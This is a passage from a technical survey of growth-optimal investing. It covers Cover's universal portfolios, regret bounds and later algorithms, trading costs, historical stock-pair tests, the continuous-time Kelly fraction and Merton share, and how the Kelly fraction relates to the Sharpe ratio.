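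In *Universal Dynamic Portfolios*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the benchmark change its weights at any time, without a signal. P is the sum of all the movements in its weights. They prove that the worst-case regret must be at least of order √(mnP), as long as P is neither negligible nor greater than about n/m. They also give a strategy that comes close to this bound. Doubling the number of periods while keeping P the same therefore multiplies the regret by about 1.4, whereas against constant weights it adds only a fixed amount.

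The difficulty comes from small changes to weights near zero. Raising an asset's weight from zero to 1% hardly affects P, but it determines whether the investor survives a period in which only that asset pays. In the market that Zhang and colleagues use for their proof, the set of rare assets that sometimes pay changes from one block of periods to the next, so the investor has to start learning again each time. Regret is much lower if the benchmark changes only occasionally. With s changes it is of order m(1 + s) log(mn), so each change adds about as much regret as starting again. Their strategy is a universal portfolio that also redistributes a little of the money among all possible portfolios every period, which lets it recover when a previously poor portfolio becomes the best.

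### Betting against a forecast

A related betting problem shows how much the starting distribution can matter. Suppose a forecaster claims that the next observation, a number X between 0 and 1, has an average of μ given everything seen so far. Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, study a bettor who can take either side of this claim at fair odds. This is equivalent to investing in two assets that pay X/μ and (1 − X)/(1 − μ) per dollar invested. If the claim is true, each asset returns an average of one dollar per dollar invested. A bettor who puts a fraction μ of their money in the first asset and 1 − μ in the second gets exactly their money back whatever X is, as if they held cash.

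Agrawal and Ramdas show that when the starting money is spread uniformly, regret never exceeds log(n + 1) + 1 and can't stay much below ½ log V, where V is the sum of the squared differences between the observations and μ. This regret is large when the claim is true, because there is then nothing to win in the long run. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem on random sums, the best fixed bet in hindsight reaches a log wealth of only about log log V, and that bet approaches holding cash.

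Agrawal and Ramdas therefore start with much more money in portfolios close to cash, but leave some in every other portfolio. Their strategy keeps a regret of order log n for every sequence of observations. If the claim is true and V grows without limit, the regret is also eventually at most about log log V, with probability 1, and they prove that no smaller multiple of log log V is possible. When V is a million, ½ log V is 6.9 and log log V is 2.6, though the constants in the bounds still matter at that size. If the observations are independent draws from a distribution whose average differs from μ, the strategy's wealth grows as fast in the long run as that of the best fixed bet.

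This combination requires the observations to have fixed limits. *Eventually LIL Regret* (2025) obtains a similar log log bound for unbounded observations, but Agrawal and Ramdas note that worst-case regret is then unlimited. They also analyse a simpler combination, which puts half the money into each of two strategies and never moves it between them. The bettor's regret is then at most log 2, or about 0.69, above the smaller of the two strategies' regrets. A stock investor who splits money this way between a universal portfolio and an equally weighted one will always have at least half the wealth that the better of the two would have produced alone.

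## Computing a universal portfolio, its trading costs and its results

With two assets, an investor can compute Cover's universal portfolio in a spreadsheet. Cover used 21 sets of weights at steps of 5%, tracked what each would have earned, and took the average. At the same spacing, five assets need 10,626 sets, ten need about 10 million and twenty need about 69 billion. *On-Line Portfolio Selection Using Multiplicative Updates* (Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues, 1998) reports a computation with coarser steps of 10% that still took about 9.5 hours for nine stocks over 22 years of daily prices.

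An exact calculation also becomes impractical as the number of assets grows. The universal portfolio is equivalent to dividing the money among investors who each put everything they have into one asset a day, on a fixed schedule. Investors start with equal shares if their schedules match in how many days they hold each asset, so a computer can keep one running total for each matching group. After ten years of daily trading, it needs 2,521 totals for two assets and about 10²⁵ for ten.

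### Sampling portfolios at random

Blum and Kalai suggest picking N portfolios at random, putting 1/N of the money in each, and moving nothing between them. If the best constant rebalanced portfolio earns R times as much as the universal portfolio, then

N = (R − 1)/(ε²δ)

portfolios are enough to come within a fraction ε of the universal portfolio's wealth with probability 1 − δ. For Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, the pair in Cover's best-known test, R was 1.9. An investor who wanted to be 95% sure of coming within 5% would need 7,200 portfolios, which is easy.

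With many assets, R can be enormous, because the portfolios that do well may be a tiny fraction of all possible portfolios. For ten stocks over ten years, R can reach 10²⁵ in the worst case, and the formula then requires about 10²⁹ portfolios.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala found a way around this problem in 2002. Their method takes a random walk through the possible weights and visits portfolios in proportion to what they have earned so far. Each day the investor holds the average of the portfolios visited. Orton (2017) explains in *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* that the method works because the logarithm of past wealth is a concave function of the weights, so there is only one peak to explore.

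The running time grows polynomially with the number of assets and periods, but the powers are large. In *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection*, Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard (2022) correct a much lower figure from earlier work and estimate about m⁴n¹⁴ operations per period for m assets and n periods. For ten stocks and 2,520 days, that is about 10⁵¹ operations a day. This is an upper bound, and newer sampling methods improve on it, but Jézéquel and colleagues expect the dependence on n to remain prohibitive.

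### One multiplicative update

Helmbold and colleagues gave up the average altogether. Their investor keeps a single set of weights and adjusts it a little after each period. The new weights b′ should do well if the last price relatives x happen again, but should stay close to the old weights b. So the investor aims to maximise

η log(b′·x) − Σ b′_i log(b′_i/b_i),

where the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the learning rate η sets how fast the weights move. Replacing the logarithm of the return by a straight-line approximation gives a simple rule. Multiply each weight by

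exp(η x_i/(b·x)),

and then divide all the weights by their total so that they sum to 1.

In the example of the stock that doubles and then halves, with cash as the other asset and η = 0.05, the investor starts with half in each, so a dollar becomes $1.50 when the stock doubles. The stock's multiplier is exp(0.05 × 2/1.5) = 1.069 and the multiplier for cash is exp(0.05 × 1/1.5) = 1.034. The stock's new weight is 1.069/(1.069 + 1.034) = 50.8%, compared with 55.6% in Cover's portfolio. When the stock halves, the investor ends with $1.119, compared with $1.083 for Cover's and $1.125 for the best constant portfolio. The next update returns the stock's weight to almost exactly 50%.

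This example makes the rule look better than it is, since the investor happens to start at the best weights. In the earlier market with two kinds of ticket, overconfidence costs the investor even more than slow learning. Suppose the first ticket pays 500 times in a row. The rule then leaves less than a hundred-billionth of the money on the second ticket, so the investor loses practically everything the first time that ticket pays. Cover's portfolio would still have 1/502 of its money on the second ticket.

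The guarantee that Helmbold and colleagues prove therefore assumes that, in every period, the worst asset's price relative is at least r times the best one's. With the right learning rate, regret is at most

√(2n log m)/(2r).

For ten stocks, 2,520 days and r = 0.8, this regret bound is 67, against 36 for Cover's portfolio with starting money spread by a Dirichlet(1/2) distribution. With 100 stocks, this bound is the lower one, at 95 against 388, because it grows only with the square root of log m. The investor has to know n and r in advance to set the learning rate. A modified version needs neither value, but its regret bound grows like n^(3/4).

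### Newton steps and the 2020 open problem

The multiplicative update uses only the slope of the last period's log return. Newton-type methods also use curvature, so the investor changes the weights less in directions where past returns provide more evidence. The Online Newton Step, published in 2006, reduces regret to order G m log n, where no asset's price relative exceeds G times the portfolio's. Its computing time per period doesn't grow with the length of the record. But to keep G finite, the investor must either assume that returns never differ too much or hold a minimum amount of every asset, including the bad ones.

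van Erven, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problem*, asked the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) whether a simple rule could do without such a limit. Each period, the investor chooses the weights that maximise past log wealth plus λ Σ log b_i, for some fixed λ. With λ = 1, this is the same as adding one imaginary period per asset in which only that asset pays. After the stock doubles in the example above, the investor maximises log(1 + b) + log b + log(1 − b), which gives b = 1/√3, or 57.7%. In the ticket market the rule gives exactly Cover's portfolio. Van Erven and colleagues asked whether its regret is always of order m log n, the best possible.

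The answer is no. *Pushing the Efficiency-Regret Pareto Frontier for Online Learning of Portfolios* (Zimmert, Agarwal and Kale, 2022) showed that the regret can grow exponentially with the number of assets. According to Jézéquel and colleagues, it can be of order 2^m log n log log n when n is large enough.

Jézéquel and colleagues then fixed the rule by returning to Cover's average. They look for the bell curve that best matches how the universal portfolio spreads its money over the possible weights. Working out the best width for each possible centre adds one term to the problem, which depends on the determinant of the matrix of curvatures. Among centres with similar past wealth, this term favours those where wealth changes slowly as the weights change, as Cover's average does. The investor finds the centre of the curve with a few Newton steps and holds the weights at that point.

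The resulting method, VB-FTRL, has regret of order m log(n + m), matching Cover's up to a constant factor. It takes about m²n operations per period, and Jézéquel and colleagues say a personal computer can handle thousands of assets and periods.

The table compares the main methods for ten stocks and 2,520 days. The proofs leave constant factors unspecified, so the regret figures are rough estimates calculated with every constant set to 1. Most of the formulas come from Jézéquel and colleagues. The running time for BISONS, a method by Zimmert and colleagues, comes from *Online Portfolio Selection*, a web page that lists these results.

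| Method | Regret grows like | Value | Operations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover's average by random walk | m log n | 78 | 10⁵¹ |
| Multiplicative update | G√(n log m) | 76 × G | 10 |
| Online Newton Step | G m log n | 78 × G | 1,000 |
| Soft-Bayes | √(mn log m) | 240 | 10 |
| BISONS | m² (log n)² | 6,100 | 1,000 |
| AdaMix+DONS | m² (log n)⁵ | 2.9 million | 1,000 |
| VB-FTRL | m log n | 78 | 250,000 |

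A practical method with regret of the best possible order has existed since 2022, but each day's calculation takes longer as the record grows. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues still named VB-FTRL and AdaMix+DONS as the two methods on the frontier. AdaMix+DONS needs a fixed amount of computation per period but has higher regret. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the web page lists a method that combines fixed computation per period with worst-case regret of order m log n.

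The frontier describes very long records, and ten years is too short for it to matter. An investor who rebalances to equal weights earns at least 1/m of the best portfolio's return each period, so the regret can't exceed n log m, which is 5,800 here. The formulas for BISONS and AdaMix+DONS give larger values. Soft-Bayes, which moves the weights part of the way towards what they would be without trading, looks far better over ten years, even though its regret eventually grows faster.

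### The Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark test

Cover tested his universal portfolio on pairs of New York shares over the 22 years to 1985. Helmbold and colleagues repeated the tests with the multiplicative update at a learning rate of 0.05. The table shows what $1 became, before trading costs. The universal portfolio's results come from Cover for the first three pairs and from Helmbold and colleagues for the last.

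| Pair | Each stock alone | Best rebalanced portfolio | Universal portfolio | Multiplicative update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark | $8.9 and $4.1 | $73.6 | $38.7 | $70.9 |
| Commercial Metals and Kin Ark | $52.0 and $4.1 | $144.0 | $78.5 | $110.2 |
| Commercial Metals and Mei Corp | $52.0 and $22.9 | $103.0 | $72.6 | $97.9 |
| IBM and Coca-Cola | $13.4 for the better one | $15.1 | $14.2 | $14.9 |

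(Helmbold and colleagues get $40.0 for the universal portfolio on the first pair. Most of the difference probably comes from Cover's 5% steps.)

In the first row, the universal portfolio earned more than four times as much as the better stock. But Cover says he chose these two stocks for their volatility. Their daily returns had standard deviations of 3.4% and 5.0% and a correlation of only 0.04, which is close to ideal for a strategy that profits from rebalancing. The test shows that the method can capture such a gain even when the investor doesn't know the best weights in advance. The result isn't evidence of how often an investor would find such a pair, especially since Cover picked this one after seeing the prices.

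The results for IBM and Coca-Cola are a better guide to large, steady companies. The two stocks had standard deviations of 1.3% and 1.4% and a correlation of 0.39. The universal portfolio returned 12.8% a year on this pair, compared with 12.5% for the better stock. That might please an investor who could not tell in advance which stock would do better, but trading costs could easily wipe out the 0.3-point difference.

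Cover also let the investor buy Commercial Metals and Kin Ark with half the money borrowed at 6% a year. Kin Ark bought this way lost almost everything, and Commercial Metals turned $1 into $19.7, much less than without borrowing. The universal portfolio's final value still rose from $78.5 to $98.4, because a little leverage helped when the investor rebalanced every day. The best portfolio in hindsight reached $262.4, so the two extra choices also raised regret from 0.6 to 1.0.

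### Why the weaker guarantee earned more

The multiplicative update beat the universal portfolio on all four pairs, although its guarantee is weaker. Helmbold and colleagues suggest that methods with strong guarantees protect against unusual markets but do worse in ordinary ones. Within Cover's method, spreading the starting money uniformly also earned more than spreading it according to a Dirichlet(1/2) distribution, despite a weaker guarantee.

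On the first pair, the multiplicative update may have done well simply because it starts at 50% in each stock and moves slowly, and the best weights were 55% and 45%. Cover's bell-curve formula implies that an investor who rebalanced to an even split every day would have ended with about $71. That is as much as the multiplicative update earned and nearly twice as much as the universal portfolio, which started with a lot of money in lopsided portfolios. The comparison is therefore good evidence for staying near an even split in that market, but weak evidence that the update learns well.

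The multiplicative update also beat the universal portfolio in tests with more stocks. Helmbold and colleagues sorted 36 stocks by volatility into three groups of twelve. For the most volatile group, the update turned $1 into $150 and the universal portfolio turned it into $81. For the least volatile group, the figures were $15.6 and $12.4. The update also did better on average in random selections of stocks. With more than nine stocks, they had to estimate the universal portfolio from 100 million random sets of weights, which may have understated its wealth. They chose a learning rate of 0.05 after seeing the data, but in the test with borrowing, rates from 0.01 to 0.15 also beat the universal portfolio and only 0.20 did worse.

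They also tried adding side information: which stock had risen most over the last 100 days. This raised the universal portfolio's result from $40 to $87 for Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, and from $14 to $21 for IBM and Coca-Cola. Investors had access to this information at the time, but following recent winners every day could involve a lot of trading.

### Poor early growth

Cover acknowledged in Stanford News Service's *Universal portfolios take investors back to the future* (2000) that his portfolio adapts slowly, since it sometimes takes "hundreds of days" before the best portfolios dominate the average. He added that "no one's making money off it yet".

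In *Adaptive Universal Portfolios*, O'Sullivan and Edelman (2013) tried to speed up Cover's universal portfolio. They rank all the portfolios by past wealth and average them, giving each one half the weight of the one ranked above it. With two stocks and allocations in steps of 1%, there are 101 portfolios, and the top ten get nearly all the weight. Their version earned more than Cover's on pairs such as IBM and Ford from 1970 to 1973, and IBM and Boeing from 1980 to 1987.

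When O'Sullivan and Edelman extended the IBM and Boeing test to 1989, the October 1987 crash hurt their version more than Cover's, and it finished slightly behind. They blame its habit of chasing past winners. In the double-or-halve market, their investor would hold about 99% in the stock after it doubles, just before it halves. They argue that their version still matches the best constant rebalanced portfolio in the long run, but their proof allows it to fall behind Cover's by a factor of 1 − ε every period. Unless ε shrinks quickly, that loss compounds and lowers the growth rate. Tests on a few pairs over three to nine years are too little evidence to settle which version is better.

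### Trading costs

None of these results allow for trading costs, and a rebalancing investor trades every day. Blum and Kalai charge a commission c on every dollar of purchases. (If the broker charges for sales too, c is the sum of the two rates.) They keep Cover's imaginary managers, one for each set of portfolio weights, but weight each manager by wealth after costs, so managers whose portfolios need a lot of trading gradually lose influence. The investor also pays less than the managers would separately, because one manager's purchases can cancel another's sales.

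The guarantee barely changes. In the proof without costs, a manager with weights close to the best ones earns at least 1 − α times as much as the best portfolio each period. With costs, this manager pays at most an extra fraction cα to return to slightly different weights. The period's wealth is then at least

(1 − α)(1 − cα) ≥ (1 − α)^(1+c)

times that of the best portfolio. The rest of the proof goes through with (1 + c)n in place of n, so

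regret ≤ (m − 1) log((1 + c)n + 1).

For ten stocks, ten years of daily trading and a 2% commission on both purchases and sales, the bound rises only from 70.5 to 70.8.

Trading costs still matter, because regret now compares the investor with the best portfolio after that portfolio's own costs, which can be large. For Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, the volatilities imply that an investor who rebalanced to the best weights every day would buy shares worth about 1.2% of wealth a day, or three times wealth in a year. At 2% each way, trading would reduce growth by roughly 12 percentage points a year, from about 20% to 8%, which is below the 10% from holding Iroquois alone. At 0.1% each way, it would reduce growth by only about 0.6 points. Even then, some of the measured gain may be unreal, because a closing price that only switches between buyers' and sellers' quotes looks like volatility that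 a trader could exploit.

Trading less often helps because the amount traded in a year grows with the square root of the number of rebalancing dates, while the gain from rebalancing depends mainly on how volatile the stocks are. Monthly rebalancing would cut the cost for this pair from about 12 points to under 3. Blum and Kalai rebalanced monthly when they tested the universal portfolio on the same 22 years of New York prices with 2% commissions each way. On one set of stocks, the portfolio still did much better than the average stock, but its gains were no longer spectacular. On other sets it did less well. The multiplicative update usually earned more in these tests too, although it has no guarantee once there are trading costs.

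As Blum and Kalai raised the commission, the best constant rebalanced portfolio eventually became a single stock, which needs no trading, so further increases could not reduce its return. The universal portfolio's return kept falling because it starts with money in every constant rebalanced portfolio, including those that trade heavily.

Cover suggested trading only when the improvement in the growth rate is worth more than the cost. However, no strategy can guarantee to keep up with the best rebalancing dates chosen in hindsight, even when trading is free. Blum and Kalai prove this with two stocks. In each period, one of them, chosen at random, loses everything and the other keeps its value. An investor without foresight loses half their money each period on average. An investor who knows when the losing stock will change can rebalance only then, and after ten periods has on average at least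 38 times as much as the investor without foresight.

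## The continuous-time formula: excess return divided by variance

Cover's universal portfolio requires no forecast of returns. An investor who is willing to estimate an asset's mean return and variance can find the Kelly fraction with one division. If m is the asset's mean return per year, s² is its variance per year and r is the risk-free rate, the formula is

f* = (m − r)/s².

The formula is exact in a model where prices move continuously and the investor can trade at any moment. It also extends to any number of correlated assets.

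### From two outcomes to continuous trading

Thorp starts with an asset that returns either m + s or m − s over a year, with equal probability. The investor puts a fraction f of wealth into it and earns r on the rest, so the portfolio's mean return is a = r + f(m − r).

Now split the year into n equal steps and keep the year's total mean and variance the same. Each step has a mean of a/n and a variance of f²s²/n, so its standard deviation is fs/√n. Wealth changes each time by a factor of 1 + a/n + fs/√n or 1 + a/n − fs/√n. The average logarithm of the two factors is half the logarithm of their product, and there are n steps, so the growth rate for the year is

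(n/2) log((1 + a/n)² − f²s²/n).

Apart from a term of order 1/n², the expression inside the logarithm is 1 + (2a − f²s²)/n. The logarithm of 1 + y is close to y when y is small, so as n increases the growth rate settles at

g(f) = r + f(m − r) − f²s²/2.

The rough rule that growth equals the mean return minus half the variance is therefore exact in the limit. The slope of g is m − r − fs², which is zero at f* = (m − r)/s². The growth rate at f* is r + (m − r)²/(2s²).

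The earlier asset gains 20% or loses 10% in a year, and cash earns nothing. Its exact Kelly fraction is the mean divided by the product of the gain and the loss, which is 2.5 with one yearly step. With monthly steps, the asset gains 4.75% or loses 3.91%, and the best fraction is 2.24. With 252 daily steps, the best fraction is 2.223, close to the formula's 0.05/0.0225 = 2.222. As the steps get shorter, the product of the gain and the loss approaches the variance because the mean of each step shrinks faster than its standard deviation.

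Thorp says that any bounded distribution of steps with the same mean and variance leads to the same limit. Skewness does not affect the limit because a typical step is of order 1/√n. The squares of n such steps sum to a fixed amount, while their cubes sum to order 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows.

In this model f can exceed 1 or fall below 0 without danger of ruin in a single step, but the investor has to keep trading. Someone with $100 and a fraction of 2.22 holds $222 of the asset and owes $122. If the asset rises 1%, wealth rises to $102.22 and the right holding is now $227.16, so the investor buys another $2.72. After a fall, the investor sells. An investor whose fraction is between 0 and 1 sells after a rise and buys after a fall.

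### Thorp's S&P 500 example

Thorp used historical data to roughly estimate an 11% mean return and a 15% standard deviation for the S&P 500, with cash at 6%. The Kelly fraction is 0.05/0.0225 = 2.22, so the investor borrows $1.22 for every dollar of their own.

| | Index without borrowing | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction in the index | 1 | 2.22 |
| Growth rate per year | 9.9% | 11.6% |
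| Standard deviation per year | 15% | 33% |
| Years until the chance of being ahead of the start is 84% | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Borrowing adds only 1.7 percentage points of growth and more than doubles the standard deviation. Even this gain depends on being able to borrow at 6%, the same rate cash earns, and on prices never jumping.

A tax that takes a share T of every gain and immediately refunds the same share of every loss would raise the best fraction. It multiplies the excess return by 1 − T and the variance by (1 − T)², so it multiplies the best fraction by 1/(1 − T). At the 45% rate that Thorp gives for a high-income Californian, the fraction for the index would be 4.04. Thorp warns that margin rules usually forbid such leverage and that it is dangerous for an investor who can't adjust continuously.

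### Who had the formula first

The economist Robert Merton had already derived the formula by another route. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, considered an investor who decides at every moment how much to spend and how much to put at risk, and who wants the highest expected utility from spending over a lifetime. He assumed that the investor's relative risk aversion, δ, is the same at every level of wealth. The best fraction is then

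(m − r)/(δs²),

whatever the investor's wealth or age. Logarithmic utility has δ = 1, which gives the Kelly fraction. Merton did not work through this case separately, but he pointed out in a note that the rule covers it. He also gave the form for several assets. Some investors now call the fraction the "Merton share", as in Elm Wealth's *Merton Share Derivations* (2024).

Merton's rule determines how far investors without log utility should depart from Kelly. An investor with square-root utility has δ = ½ and holds twice the Kelly fraction, while one whose utility is −1/wealth has δ = 2 and holds half of it. On the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, these two investors staked about 38% and 10% of their wealth, compared with Kelly's 20%.

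Merton also found that the share of wealth a log investor spends does not depend on the mean or variance of returns. A log investor who lives off a portfolio can therefore decide separately how much to spend and how much to invest in the asset.

Thorp presented his derivation at a conference in 1997. He maximised growth directly, with no spending and no lifetime utility.

Ralph Vince has a smaller claim to the continuous-time formula. In a note to his 2009 article, he credited it to his own 1992 book and, independently, to Thorp, without mentioning Merton. But the book covers a narrower problem. Vince takes the fully invested portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio (mean excess return divided by its standard deviation) and considers how far to leverage it for the fastest growth. He says that (m − r)/s² approximates the answer and refers to a 1967 article by Henry Latané and Donald Tuttle,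 but he does not derive the formula from continuous trading.

Vince's example is a portfolio with a mean return of 12.8% and a variance of 0.0667 per period. With a risk-free rate of zero, the formula gives leverage of 1.92. Vince had already found the same portfolio by looking for the point where the mean return equals the variance, but the match is not independent evidence, because leverage of q multiplies the mean by q and the variance by q², making them equal exactly when q is the mean divided by the variance. Vince's own formula for the geometric mean return peaks at leverage of 2.54, where it gives 15.1% per period, compared with 14.3% at 1.92. The continuous-time formula is a close approximation only when returns per period are small, and these are too large. Vince gave traders this useful rule in 1992, but Merton had derived the formula in 1969.

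### Several correlated assets

With several assets, the portfolio's variance includes every covariance. Let s_ij be the covariance between assets i and j, with s_ii the variance of asset i. The growth rate is

g = r + Σ f_i (m_i − r) − ½ Σ Σ f_i f_j s_ij.

Setting the slope for each asset to zero gives

m_i − r = Σ_j s_ij f_j.

The right-hand side is the covariance between asset i and the whole portfolio, so at the optimum each asset's excess return equals its covariance with the portfolio. If the excess return is higher, buying a little more of the asset raises growth.

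There is one such equation for each asset, and matrix algebra solves them together. Write C for the covariance matrix, M − R for the column of excess returns and F* for the column of best fractions. Then

F* = C⁻¹(M − R),

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. If the assets are uncorrelated, each fraction is the asset's own excess return divided by its own variance. The rest of the joint distribution has no effect in this model, because it only matters when individual steps are large.

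The problem now has the mean-variance form that Markowitz studied. Brockwell (2021) points out in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* that Kelly's criterion and Markowitz's optimisation give the same leverage.

C has no inverse if one asset duplicates a mix of the others. Thorp's example is Berkshire Hathaway's two classes of shares. At the time, an owner could convert one A share into 30 B shares. If the A price were always exactly 30 times the B price, an investor could divide the same money between the two classes in any way without changing the portfolio's return, so no single pair of fractions would be best.

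### Two assets at different correlations

Suppose the first asset has an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20%. The second has an excess return of 4% and a volatility of 15%. For a correlation of ρ, the formula for the second asset's fraction is

f_2 = (0.04/0.15 − ρ × 0.06/0.20) / (0.15 (1 − ρ²)),

and swapping the two assets' figures gives f_1.

| Correlation | First asset | Second asset | Growth above the risk-free rate |
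|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.78 | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 5.4% |
| 0.889 | 1.50 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | −0.12 | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.05 | −10.16 | 6.8% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the investor holds less of both assets because they often lose together. At 0.9, the investor sells the second asset short, even though it is expected to earn 4 percentage points more than cash.

We can see why by starting with an investor who holds only the first asset, at its own Kelly fraction of 1.5. The second asset's covariance with this portfolio is 1.5 × 0.20 × 0.15 × ρ, or 4.5% times ρ. This equals the second asset's 4% excess return when ρ = 0.04/0.045 = 0.889, so at that correlation the investor gains nothing by buying or selling the second asset. The investor buys some at a lower correlation, because its excess return is then higher than the covariance, and sells it short at a higher one.

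The first asset can also substitute for the second. When the first moves by 1%, the second moves by 0.75ρ% on average, so holding 0.75ρ dollars of the first gives the same average movement as holding one dollar of the second. This substitute position earns an excess return of 4.5% times ρ, which is more than the second asset earns when the correlation is above 0.889. The second asset is then more useful as a hedge, and the investor sells it short to offset part of a larger position in the first.

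As the correlation approaches 1, the hedge improves and both positions grow without limit. Raising the correlation from just 0.9 to 0.99 increases the short position from 12% of wealth to ten times wealth.

### Limits on borrowing

Thorp reports a portfolio that Art Quaife worked out for a company in 1997, using 63 months of returns. The company could hold Berkshire Hathaway, the biotechnology company BioTime, an S&P 500 fund and Treasury bills. The table gives the best fractions under three borrowing rules.

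| Borrowing rule | Berkshire Hathaway | BioTime | S&P 500 fund | Calculated growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 | 36% |
| Up to 100% of wealth | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 62% |
| No limit | 6.26 | 1.18 | 12.61 | 210% |

The fund is the largest holding when borrowing is unlimited, but the portfolio holds none of it under either limit. Its return was modest but its volatility was only 9%, so its excess return was very high relative to its variance. An investor who can borrow freely needs a very large position to make use of this. When borrowing is limited, money in the fund can't go into Berkshire, which had a much higher return.

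Thorp said it would be foolish to choose the unlimited portfolio. It holds about 20 times the company's wealth in shares, so the company would lose everything if all three holdings fell by 5% together before it could trade. This could not happen in the model, where the company can always sell during the fall.

### Betting more or less than the Kelly amount

The growth rate in the continuous model is a parabola. If an investor holds a share c of every position in the Kelly portfolio, with the rest in cash or borrowed, growth above the risk-free rate is

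c(2 − c)

times its maximum. Half the Kelly portfolio earns three quarters of the maximum excess growth and has half the standard deviation. One and a half times the Kelly portfolio also earns three quarters, but with three times the standard deviation of half Kelly. Doubling the Kelly portfolio earns no excess growth at all. Merton's square-root investor does exactly this.

In the S&P 500 example, double Kelly is a fraction of 4.44. At that fraction, the investor's wealth still grows at the 6% that cash earns, but with large swings. Growth falls to zero at a fraction of 5.43, and at higher fractions wealth shrinks towards nothing.

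The same model gives the chance of a large loss. In any model where log wealth drifts upwards at a rate M with a variance of V per year, the chance of ever falling to a share x of starting wealth is x^(2M/V). Suppose the risk-free rate is zero. For a share c of the Kelly portfolio, 2M/V works out to (2 − c)/c, so the chance is

x^(2/c − 1).

The mean and variance of the assets cancel out. They affect how soon a loss is likely to happen but not whether it ever will.

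| Share of the Kelly portfolio | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

In this model, a full Kelly investor has a 50% chance of at some point falling to half the starting wealth, and a 10% chance of falling to a tenth. A rival who holds only cash therefore has a 1/λ chance of ever being λ times as rich as the Kelly investor, which is the highest chance Algoet and Cover's limit allows.

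If cash earns interest, the same formula applies to wealth measured against a cash account, and the chance of wealth ever falling to a given fraction of its starting dollar value is lower. In Thorp's S&P 500 example at full Kelly, the chance of wealth ever falling to half its starting dollar value is 24%.

Smaller positions also make it less likely that an investor is still behind after many years. Suppose cash earns nothing and the Kelly portfolio grows at 10% a year. It takes 80 years before the investor has a 98% chance of having more than at the start, by which time the median investor has nearly 3,000 times the original wealth. At half Kelly it takes about 36 years. (Thorp prints 26.7 years, but this assumes that half Kelly also grows at 10%, when it grows at 7.5%.)

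An investor whose wealth must never fall below a fixed limit can apply the Kelly fraction to only the money above it. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (Nielsen, 2013) gives this as the solution for a trader who would be permanently shut down at that limit. With $100, a limit of $75 and a Kelly fraction of 2.22, the trader would put 2.22 × $25, or about $56, into the asset. The position shrinks towards zero as wealth approaches the limit, so a trader who gets close to it can stay there for a long time.

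### Use the drift, not the mean log return

The m in the formula is the drift, the average rate of ordinary percentage returns over short periods. Many data sets report the average of log returns instead. In Merton's model, the mean log return is m − s²/2. Putting it in place of m gives

(m − s²/2 − r)/s² = f* − ½.

The mistake therefore lowers a single asset's fraction by exactly 0.5, whatever its return and volatility. It counts the variance twice, because the growth formula already subtracts a variance term. With Thorp's S&P 500 figures, an investor who used the mean log return of 9.9% would hold 1.72 times wealth instead of 2.22.

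The error matters most for volatile assets with small Kelly fractions. If an asset's mean log return equals the risk-free rate, the wrong calculation gives a fraction of zero, when the best fraction is one half. One example is the stock that doubles or halves while cash earns nothing. Its mean log return is zero, and the best portfolio keeps half its money in it.

From 1992 to 1997, BioTime's log returns averaged 22% a year with a standard deviation of 77%, while Treasury bills earned about 4%. An investor choosing only between BioTime and bills would hold 30% in BioTime if they used the log average as the drift. Adding half the variance raises the drift to about 52% and the fraction to 80%. A published compound growth rate needs the same correction, because variance has already reduced it. The logarithm of one plus the yearly rate gives the continuous rate, and adding half the variance gives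 the drift.

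## How the Kelly fraction and the Sharpe ratio are related

The Sharpe ratio is an asset's mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of its excess return. The Kelly fraction divides the same mean by the variance, so an investor who knows the volatility can convert one into the other. Investors mostly use the Sharpe ratio to rank funds, and they use the Kelly fraction to decide how much to hold. A fund with a higher Sharpe ratio doesn't always make wealth grow faster.

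The economist William Sharpe introduced the Sharpe ratio in *Mutual Fund Performance* (1966) as the "reward-to-variability ratio" and revised it in *The Sharpe Ratio* (1994). The revised version divides the average difference between a fund's return and a benchmark's return by the standard deviation of that difference. The benchmark's return can change from period to period. If the benchmark is cash at a constant rate, the two versions agree.

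### Three links

Write S for the Sharpe ratio (m − r)/s, where m is the asset's mean return, r the risk-free rate and s the volatility. In the continuous-time model the Kelly fraction is

f* = (m − r)/s² = S/s.

The volatility of the whole portfolio is the fraction times the asset's volatility, so at the Kelly fraction it is

f*s = S.

Putting f* into the growth formula r + f(m − r) − f²s²/2 gives

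g(f*) = r + S²/2.

An asset with an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 15% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and a Kelly fraction of 0.4/0.15 = 2.67. The Kelly portfolio has a volatility of 40% and grows 8 percentage points a year faster than cash. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) treats these figures as typical of the S&P 500, with an 8% return and a 2% cash rate, and gives a half-Kelly fraction of 1.33.

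For a given Sharpe ratio, the Kelly investor's volatility doesn't depend on the asset's. A bond fund with an excess return of 2% and a volatility of 5% also has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, so the investor would hold eight times their wealth in it and have the same 40% volatility and the same 8% of extra growth. A Kelly investor borrows whenever the Sharpe ratio is higher than the asset's volatility, which is the same as Thorp's condition that m exceeds r + s².

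The growth formula also gives the cost of choosing the wrong size. An investor whose portfolio has a volatility of v grows at

r + Sv − v²/2 = r + S²/2 − (S − v)²/2.

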